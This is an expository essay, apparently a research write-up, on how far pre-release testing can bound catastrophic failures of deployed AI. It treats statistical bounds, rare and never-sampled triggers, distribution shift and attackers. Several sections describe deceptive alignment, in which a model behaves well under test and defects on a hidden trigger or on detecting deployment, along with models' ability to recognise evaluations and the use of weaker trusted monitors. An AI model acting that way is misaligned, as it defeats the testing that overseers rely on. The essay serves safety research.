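# Rare and Never-Sampled Inputs in Bounding the Risk of AI Deployment

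## Failure probabilities and the inputs they are computed over

The failure probability of an AI system is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the system do something catastrophic. Developers estimate it before release by running the system on many inputs and counting the failures. They would like to use this estimate to bound the risk after deployment, but the count covers only the inputs they tested, and a deployed system will receive others. Some of those are just uncommon, and a longer test would have included them. Others could not have appeared in any test of realistic length, in some cases because nobody at the time knew how to write them down.

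The notation comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x), and a function C that returns 1 if the output has some property and 0 if it does not. If P is the distribution that supplies the inputs, the failure probability is

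Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ~ P.

The input x can be a one-line question or a long bundle of documents. The notation treats M as deterministic, although most language models generate text partly at random. Hilton notes in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, that this loses no generality, because the random bits can be counted as part of the input. Some recent work addresses a narrower problem, in which the prompt is fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, estimates how often a given query produces a harmful answer, and reaches probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. That helps a developer who already has a worrying prompt, but it doesn't show which prompts the system will receive.

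C is the catastrophe detector, a procedure that labels an output as catastrophic or not. Mark Xu's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), an essay for ARC, defines a catastrophic behavior as one that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth meets this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. Xu's example is an engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action, with a detector that flags any action leading to large-scale harm. Xu concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector of this kind. His default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's suggestions, with extra time and the ability to question it. If the weaker system cannot recognize some class of catastrophe, the measured failure probability can be zero for a dangerous system. Even a perfect detector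 labels only the outputs the system has produced, and those depend on P.

### Where test inputs come from

P, the sampling distribution, is the distribution of inputs over which the developer computes the failure probability. It may be the training data, but more often it is a collection of evaluation prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual industry mix as synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real user prompts that evaluators picked because they were difficult or adversarial. Researchers sometimes specify P exactly. For example, one of Wu and Hilton's distributions consists of strings of hexadecimal characters, with each piece chosen independently.

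Xu suggests treating a red team, a group that hunts for inputs on which the system fails, as a distribution over inputs. Whatever the team does, by hand or with the help of other AI systems, is a process that produces inputs, and one can ask how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. A team that searched for a month and found nothing may still have been using a method with a small chance of success, and one could try to estimate that chance.

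Q, the deployment distribution, is the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. The developer does not fully know it in advance, and past traffic is the natural substitute. OpenAI researchers tested this substitute by taking conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply, having the new model write another, and counting the misbehavior. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, separated the error for GPT-5.4 into a part due to the changed mix of conversations and a part due to an imperfect copy of the production environment. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

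So P can be close to Q for common misbehavior between successive versions of one product. But OpenAI says the method's lower limit is about one failure in 200,000 messages, and warns that old traffic may be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool or a world event. Its ChatGPT experiments also excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so these conversations had zero probability under P, however often users started them. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability, so conversations with attachments were outside the support of this P.

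Test inputs can also differ from real ones in ways that the system can detect. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, the model classified 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all of the traditional, mostly synthetic test sets as evaluations. A model that can tell the two apart could behave differently on them, though this result doesn't show whether it does.

### Two faults and a forty-digit number

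Suppose that every prompt to a system, in both testing and use, includes a random 40-digit reference number, and that the system has two faults. Fault A occurs when the last 7 digits match a fixed string, which has probability 10⁻⁷. Fault B occurs only when all 40 digits match a fixed number, which has probability 10⁻⁴⁰. In each case, the matching digits are the trigger, meaning the feature of the input that makes the system switch from acceptable to catastrophic behavior.

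The developer runs a million tests. The chance that none of them triggers fault A is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%, so testing will probably miss the fault. After release, people use the product a billion times, and fault A causes about 100 catastrophes. OpenAI gives nearly the same arithmetic for its own method, noting that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of a million.

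A developer can still find Fault A. A hundred million tests would almost certainly expose it, and a tester who suspected the last 7 digits could try all ten million endings. The inputs that trigger it are rare inputs, meaning that they are improbable under the sampling distribution but would turn up with enough draws or a feasible search.

Fault B is out of reach of both. A tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need some 3 × 10²³ years to get through them all. Users won't run into it either as long as the numbers stay random, because a billion uses give an expected 10⁻³¹ failures. But the number could also get into prompts by some route other than chance, and fault B would then fire immediately, every time. Somebody who knows about the fault might paste the number in, or a software update might start stamping one reference number on every message, and it might happen to be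 that one. Fault B's trigger is a never-sampled input, one whose probability under the sampling distribution is zero, or so small that no feasible number of draws would produce it.

The definition deliberately covers both the 40-digit number, which is in the random generator's support with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and a reference number containing a letter, which is outside the support and has probability zero. That difference can be decisive in mathematics, but it doesn't matter to a tester because neither input will ever come up.

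Whether a fault's inputs count as "rare" or "never-sampled" depends on the probability of the whole set of inputs that trigger it, under a particular distribution. The probability of a single input doesn't settle this. Each prompt in the million tests had a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, because it contained one particular 40-digit number, and the developer ran those prompts without any trouble. If a developer changes the distribution, the label changes too. A developer who learned the number that triggers fault B could type it in and find the fault with a single test. Improbable inputs that the developer knows about and can construct are among the easiest to check.

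The hard cases, both of which Xu names, are inputs that testers have not thought of and inputs that they can describe but cannot make. An AI system might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody can yet solve or, in Hilton's example, for evidence that the year is 2032.

### How the question arose

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it can do so safely. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues cite this scenario in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and analyze how machine learning could produce a system that waits in this way. They give three conditions for a system to behave well even though its objective differs from the one its training rewards. The system must care about outcomes beyond the next adjustment to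 its parameters, have some picture of what its training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A system that meets all three has a reason to do what its trainers want for as long as they can change it. This behavior is called deceptive alignment, and here a deceptively aligned system means one with harmful aims that behaves well while it believes it is in training or under test.

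A small example in the paper shows the incentive. A robot moves on a 3-by-3 grid for five episodes. The designers want it to go to one corner, but its objective is to reach another. They can correct it only after the first or second episode. If the robot heads for its own corner in the first episode, they correct it, and it gets there only once. If it goes where they want twice and then switches, it gets there three times. The paper calls this switch defection and notes that it becomes visible only if the system defects at random or after some change in its inputs.

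The two ways correspond to the two faults. Fault A matches Xu's observation that a system could act catastrophically at a constant rate, low enough to go unnoticed in training but high enough that it eventually acts in deployment, where it will spend far more time. A system that waits for a specific sign that testing is over behaves like fault B, and in that case the length of the deployment does not matter. These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative. GPT-5.2's skill at spotting evaluations shows that one of the necessary abilities exists, but it is not evidence of a hidden aim.

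Xu recast this worry as an estimation problem. He argues that a deceptively aligned system will probably be wrong occasionally about whether it is being tested. Its failure probability under P will then be tiny, but still far higher than a harmless system's, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. Even an inaccurate estimate could distinguish the two systems if it reflected the deceptive system's occasional choice of catastrophe. ARC hopes to obtain such an estimate from the network's internals without ever finding a failing input. The argument depends on the system's mistake having appreciable probability under P. Xu grants in an appendix that this condition can fail if the system knows it will encounter a certain input that the testers do not know of or cannot synthesize. The testers would then be unable to determine how the system would act on that input.

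Wu and Hilton named the technical task low-probability estimation, the estimation of failure probabilities too small to measure by drawing random inputs. If the true value is far below one in n, then n random tests nearly always return zero failures, and zero failures look the same whether the truth is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They also took up the obvious objection that a behavior so rare that it never arises in training is hardly worth measuring. They gave three reasons why it is:

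- A system may handle many more inputs in deployment than in training. If a single catastrophe is unacceptable, training cannot be relied on to push the probability low enough.
- The inputs may change between training and deployment, so that events which were extremely rare become more likely. An attacker can bring this about on purpose. It can also happen through goal misgeneralization, where a system has learned an aim that matched the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere.
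- The system may be deceptively aligned and look for clues about whether it is in training or in use.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post to the paper, classifies the last of these as a special case of the second. That seems right, because the change that matters is one the system checks for.

Unlike the other two, the first reason applies even when P and Q are identical, and an accurate estimate is enough to reveal the problem. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of uses predicts fault A's hundred catastrophes before the product ships. Under distribution shift, an estimate can be exact and still describe the wrong inputs. For fault B, the developer could correctly calculate a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. That calculation would offer no protection if one prompt in a thousand later contained the number, which would make the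 density ratio (how many times more probable an input is in deployment than under the sampling distribution) 10³⁷.

A listener at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training has the same problem, since somebody must still come up with plausible situations in which the system might fail. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, makes a stronger objection in *Low Probability Estimation*. He considers the choice of input distribution crucial, and he expects that a deceptively aligned system could choose a signal that has an astronomically low probability under every distribution the testers construct.

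Their disagreement leaves two questions. What must a developer know about P, Q and the system before a small failure probability under P limits the failures under Q? If the developer cannot know this, is there still any bound on the risk?

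## What tests can bound when failures are rare

A failure probability is easiest to use when deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The developer can then bound it without a theory of how the system works, and the number of tests limits how tight the bound can be.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from P, and the system behaves acceptably on all of them. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, the developer finds the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

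(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a failure probability above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of n tests. The true probability may be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

If people then use the system N times, the expected number of failures is Np, which is at most 3N/n under the same bound. The largest volume below is about one day of ChatGPT use, reportedly over 2.5 billion messages (cited in Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

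| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Expected failures in 1 million uses, at most | In 1 billion uses | In 2.5 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 million | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 | 30 | 75 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 1 | 2.5 |

A developer has to run three tests for every use in deployment to bound the expected number of failures at one. If a single failure would be catastrophic, that bound is too loose. Holding the chance of any failure in deployment to 5% takes about 58 tests per use.

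The calculation requires independent tests, so a million rewordings of a thousand questions do not count as a million tests. It also requires the system to stay the same. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the result is a new system, and the count of failure-free tests starts again at zero.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Safety engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

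Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways to shorten the testing. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

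The other approach is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month in service but engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, the testing would take only 16 days. Butler and Finelli saw little use for this in flight control, where a computer already handles ten or more inputs a second in ordinary operation. Developers of language models are better placed, because they can run many copies at once. But a person or program must also judge whether each output is acceptable, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than producing it. A catastrophe detector that must examine a hundred million engineering plans faces the same problem.

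Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after a billion hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of surviving another billion. An observer who starts with a favorable opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the opinion. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe the million-hour figure beforehand.

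Littlewood and Strigini also explained why testing improves reliability less as it continues. Faults that often cause failures show up early and engineers remove them, which leaves the faults that seldom cause failures. After 40 failures of one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

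All of this assumes that the test inputs are statistically representative of operational use. Littlewood and Strigini stated this assumption explicitly and added that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that judges the outputs. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the particular system and on how much evidence the developer has the resources to collect.

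### Kinds of input that have not come up yet

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the fact that none failed. A developer can also look at how varied the inputs were. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

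Suppose a developer sorts 20 test prompts by subject and finds 8 about programming, 5 about translation, 3 about cooking, 2 about tax, 1 about poetry and 1 about chess. Two subjects appeared once, so the estimated probability that the next prompt is about a new subject is 2/20, or 10%.

This works because the draws are independent and come from one distribution, so any of the 20 prompts could equally well have come last. Only the poetry prompt and the chess prompt would have brought a new subject in that position, because no other prompt shares their subjects. The fraction 2/20 therefore estimates how often the last of 20 draws brings a new subject.

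The estimate depends on how the developer sorts the inputs. In the example of the 40-digit reference number, fault A occurs when the last seven digits match a fixed string. If the developer sorts a million test prompts by their last seven digits, about 905,000 endings will appear exactly once, and the estimate is about 90%. This is a useful warning that the tests have covered only about a tenth of the possible endings. A developer who sorts the same prompts by subject may get an estimate near zero while fault A is still there. Sorting by all 40 digits overstates the risk. Every number is new, so the estimate stays at 100% however long the testing lasts, even though the system handles nearly all new numbers correctly.

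The Good-Turing estimate relies on every draw being equally likely to have come last, which no longer holds if the next input comes from a different distribution. OpenAI's replay of old ChatGPT conversations, for example, left out those with file attachments. If that sample were sorted by type of attachment, it would contain a single kind, "none", and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation is of an unseen kind would be zero, even though the first user to attach a spreadsheet would supply one.

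### Forecasting a deployment larger than the test

So far each test has counted as a pass or a fail, but a query that passed can still carry a measurable risk of failure. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the ten-thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small risks to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

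For a query x, let f(x) be the probability that a randomly sampled output is a failure. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure f(x) for between 100 and 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln f(x)), which rises as f(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
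4. Extend the line to smaller fractions, such as the one query in 100,000 with the highest risk.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the fraction of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, and the largest values then follow a Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory allows two other patterns. The choice of this one is based on an analogy with how language models improve during training and on how well the line fits.

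To see how the extrapolation works, suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. The fitted line continues this pattern, so it predicts an exponent of about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a failure probability of nearly 2%. The developer may make this forecast without ever having seen a failure.

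Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

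| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety bound. Larger test sets helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast behavior over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the forecast of the highest failure probability was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

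Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have a failure probability above one half. They also forecast how often 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes) would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 in absolute probability, but it was 0.14 on the questions that most need a forecast, those where no test prompt had pushed the probability of the bad answer above one half.

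In their forecast, Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave distribution shift to later work. They note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, that users may put a model to new uses, and that even a trial release does not account for changes over time. They add that ten queries are few for fitting a line, and that a small test set may not reach the extreme tail. Their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating twice as far on a logarithmic scale, which nobody has tested.

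### Random outputs and rare inputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an ordinary input causes it only once in many attempts. With f(x) as before, the overall failure probability in testing is a sum over inputs:

Pr[failure] = Σ P(x) f(x).

In deployment Q(x) replaces P(x), while f(x) stays the same as long as the developer does not change the model or the settings for choosing words. Hilton correctly notes that the random bits can be counted as part of the input, but separating them helps here because the developer controls them and they follow the same distribution before and after release. The favorable case therefore holds automatically for randomness in the output, but it has to be assumed for the prompts.

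This makes f(x) a safer quantity to estimate, and several groups did so in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and colleagues, starts with 313 harmful requests that include no trick for getting around a model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Taking more samples can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each had answered every request about 1,000 times.

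Generating 10,000 answers per request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often. To correct for the modification, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Direct sampling used 10,000 answers per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights and uses another language model to judge the answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that this judge can make mistakes.

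Their results also show that the failure probability depends heavily on how a request is worded. They used a model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the system, and the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A precise value of f(x) for one wording is therefore weak evidence about f(x) for another. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst failure probability among unseen rewordings, but they had randomly split one collection of rewordings into test and deployment sets, so both sets had the same distribution.

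The method of Liu and colleagues needs no modified copy. It works on thousands of partly written answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort them into groups. It then copies answers in the groups with few members, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the weights of the answers so that each group keeps its total probability. Liu and colleagues tried it on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, about a million direct samples put the probability of a toxic continuation at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the average estimate over 40 runs was within about 4% of this figure for the best versions of the method. But estimates from single runs varied by more than the figure, and the gain over direct sampling was only about twofold.

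The new method did better when the definition of failure changed. After generating the samples, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a continuation counted as a failure. Two methods that had sampled for failures under the old definition then underestimated the new failure probability by about 60%, because they had rarely produced the milder continuations that now counted. Most versions of the new method were off by no more than about 2%. Developers who expect to change what their catastrophe detector flags therefore have a reason to prefer the new method.

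In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use techniques from statistical physics to study unusually difficult prose from another small story model, generating about a billion words and word fragments. They suggest using detailed estimates for a few prompts in the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. This would combine a good estimate of f(x) with a forecast over many x, but the result would still depend on where the prompts came from. Searching for bad prompts doesn't remove this dependence, because finding one failure doesn't tell us its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

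### Fault A and fault B

Fault A has a probability of 10⁻⁷, so a developer who can pay for 30 million independent tests has a 95% chance of exposing it by direct testing. A developer who thought of sorting prompts by their last seven digits could use a Good-Turing estimate to learn that a million tests were too few, though the estimate would not reveal the fault.

The forecast of Jones and colleagues would catch fault A only if prompts that nearly match its trigger were also more likely to fail. Among 1,000 test prompts, about ten would match the last two digits and one would match the last three. If the failure probability rose with each matching final digit, these prompts would supply the highest scores for the fitted line. If the fault is all or nothing, as a deliberately hidden one might be, the ten highest scores reflect something else and the line misses the fault. Methods that estimate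 f(x) for a given prompt don't help, because fault A fires every time on a prompt with the right ending and never on any other.

Fault B requires all 40 digits of a number that no feasible run of random tests will include. Even if the probability of failure rose slightly with each matching digit, a correct extrapolation to a billion random prompts would predict no failures, because the closest matches would be only about nine digits long. That prediction and the rule-of-three bound would both be correct for P. After a million tests without a failure, the bound allows at most 3,000 expected failures in a billion uses. But if a software update then put that number into one prompt in a thousand, the system would fail about a million times in a billion uses.

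## When a bound on test inputs carries over to deployment

A low failure probability in testing limits failures in deployment only if the failing inputs do not become much more likely after release. Testing could never have produced some inputs, so a low failure probability in testing does not limit how often those inputs cause failures in deployment.

Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, counting any random bits as part of the input. The failure probability in testing is P(F), the total probability that P gives to the inputs in F, and the failure probability in deployment is Q(F). Call an input covered if P gives it a positive probability, and let U be the set of uncovered inputs, which have probability zero under P. For a covered input, Q(x) equals P(x)·r(x), where r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the density ratio. Adding up all the failing inputs gives

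Q(F) = Σ P(x) r(x) + Q(F ∩ U),

where the sum runs over the covered inputs in F. This is a simple case of the Lebesgue decomposition, which splits any distribution into a part that has a density relative to another distribution and a part that has none.

P(F) constrains only the sum. An uncovered input adds nothing to P(F) whether or not the system fails on it, so Q(F ∩ U) can be anything from zero to the uncovered mass, u = Q(U), which is the share of deployment inputs that testing could not have produced. If 5% of conversations had file attachments, for example, u would be at least 0.05 for OpenAI's replay, which left them out, and the system could get a perfect score yet fail in every conversation with an attachment.

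### Three bounds on the covered part

Suppose for now that u is zero. If the density ratio never exceeds some number R, each term in the sum is at most R·P(x), so

Q(F) ≤ R·P(F).

R can be enormous because of a few odd inputs, even when P and Q are similar overall. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, needs only an average of the density ratio. For any α greater than 1,

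Q(F) ≤ (Σ P(x) r(x)^α)^(1/α) · P(F)^(1−1/α).

*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proved guarantees of this type for predictors that combine several sources of training data. The Rényi divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it depends on the same average of r(x)^α. When α is 2, that average equals the mean density ratio of an input drawn from deployment, and the bound is the square root of the product of this mean and P(F). The square root weakens the bound, so a P(F) of 10⁻⁸ gives a bound no better than 10⁻⁴. A larger α reduces this weakening but gives more weight to the highest ratios, and as α grows the bound approaches R·P(F).

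A third bound uses the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Since F is such a set,

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

This holds even when some inputs are uncovered. Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, derives a bound of the same kind for prediction errors.

To compare the three, suppose that legal prompts make up 0.1% of test prompts and 1.1% of deployment prompts, and that nothing else changes. The density ratio is then 11 for legal prompts and 0.99 for all others. Let P(F) be 10⁻⁸.

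| Bound | What the developer needs to know | Upper bound on Q(F) | Expected failures in 1 billion uses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | R = 11 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 |
| Hölder, α = 10 | Mean of r(x)¹⁰ under P = 2.6 × 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 350 |
| Hölder, α = 2 | Mean ratio in deployment = 1.1 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 105,000 |
| Total variation | Distance = 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 million |

If every failing prompt is about law, the true figure is 110, so the bound from R cannot be improved without knowing more about F. The total variation bound is useless here because it must allow for the whole extra 1% of probability falling on failing inputs. It would limit a billion uses to about one failure only if P and Q differed by no more than one part in a billion.

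The order can change. Suppose instead that one kind of prompt has probability 10⁻¹⁵ in testing and 10⁻⁹ in deployment, while everything else stays practically the same. R is now a million, and R·P(F) is 0.01. The mean ratio in deployment is only about 1.001, so the Hölder bound with α = 2 is still 10⁻⁴. But it is better to set the odd prompts aside. Even if the system failed on all of them, they would add only 10⁻⁹, which puts Q(F) at no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The general version of this step, for any threshold t, is

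Q(F) ≤ t·P(F) + Q(r > t),

where Q(r > t) is the probability that a deployment input has a density ratio above t. An uncovered input has an infinite ratio and always counts toward Q(r > t). So does an input with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ in testing, if it turns up in deployment with any noticeable frequency. For practical purposes, then, the uncovered mass includes both kinds of never-sampled input.

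These formulas also show how the two faults in the 40-digit reference number differ. If someone made every deployment prompt contain the trigger, the density ratio would be 10⁷ for fault A and 10⁴⁰ for fault B. To keep Q(F) below 10⁻⁹ after this shift, the developer would have to show that P(F) is below 10⁻¹⁶ for fault A or 10⁻⁴⁹ for fault B, and no number of random tests can show either. Both thresholds are also lower than the probability of a single trigger, so R·P(F) is small only when F is empty, and it is no longer really a statistical bound. An exhaustive search could establish that F is empty for triggers like fault A's but not for those like fault B's.

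### Attackers and optimizers

An attacker raises the density ratio on purpose, but some methods of attack limit how high it can go. Suppose an attacker draws N inputs from P and submits the one that looks most likely to cause a failure. An input can be submitted only if it came up in the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N·P(x). The density ratio is therefore at most N, however good the attacker's judgment is, and

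Q(F) ≤ N·P(F).

An attacker who makes N draws and recognizes every failing input succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P(F))^N. For fault A, this is about 63% with ten million draws. For fault B, the probability is only 10⁻²⁸ even with a trillion draws. If several attackers make a billion draws between them, the expected number of successful submissions is at most a billion times P(F), no matter how they divide the draws.

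Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same factor to limit an AI system's choice of actions. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so a disastrous action with a base probability of one in a million has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. Here P and Q are distributions over actions rather than inputs, and R is 1/q.

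A smaller q makes the chosen actions more useful by the system's own measure but weakens the bound in proportion. *When to use quantilization* concludes that imitating the base distribution is best for many goals, and that quantilization is worthwhile when some fairly common actions do much better than imitation. If the system quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, so after five choices with q at 1%, some sequence of actions may be 10¹⁰ times as probable as under the base distribution. Taylor's factor of 100 applies to the whole task only if the system ranks complete plans and chooses once.

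An attacker who optimizes freely has no such limit. Someone who repeatedly edits a prompt based on the system's responses is not drawing from P and may end up submitting the same input x every time, which gives a density ratio of 1/P(x). If fault B's failure probability rose measurably with each correct digit, the attacker could find the number one digit at a time in at most 400 attempts. The developer could run the same search, so the trigger would be a rare input. If the fault is all or nothing, neither gets any guidance from the responses.

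### Long tasks

In a long task, the system's own actions affect the inputs it receives later. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this for systems that learn by copying an expert. It considers a system that errs with average probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. Until its first error, the system acts as the expert would, so it is still in states the expert visits. The chance that the first error comes at a particular step is at most the chance of an error at that step on the expert's own path. Over T steps, the chance of any error is therefore at most Tε.

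If a system's error probability ε is one in a million per step on familiar inputs, the probability of at least one error in a task of T = 10,000 steps is about Tε, or 1%. After an error, the system may enter states that the expert never visited, where the test results guarantee nothing. In the worst case it errs at every remaining step, and the expected number of errors can approach T²ε, which is 100 in this example. If all 10,000 inputs had come independently from the familiar distribution, the expected number would have been 0.01.

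The quadratic growth can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the predictor receives the correct previous output during training but its own previous output in use. By the paper's formula, a predictor with an error rate of one in 1,000 makes on average about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if its mistakes did not affect later inputs.

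They also give a better bound for errors that the expert could recover from. If one error never adds more than k to the total cost, the total extra cost is at most kTε. This bound applies only if the system's error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works toward this by repeatedly running the system, recording what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retraining with these examples added to the data. It outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

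DAgger makes P reflect the situations that the system's own behavior leads to. A developer can do the same with tests by letting an AI agent carry out whole tasks in a simulation instead of showing it isolated steps. This approach doesn't address outside changes, such as a software update. It also requires that mistakes be tolerable while the developer collects the data, and that an expert know the right action in strange states.

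### Two systems with the same test results

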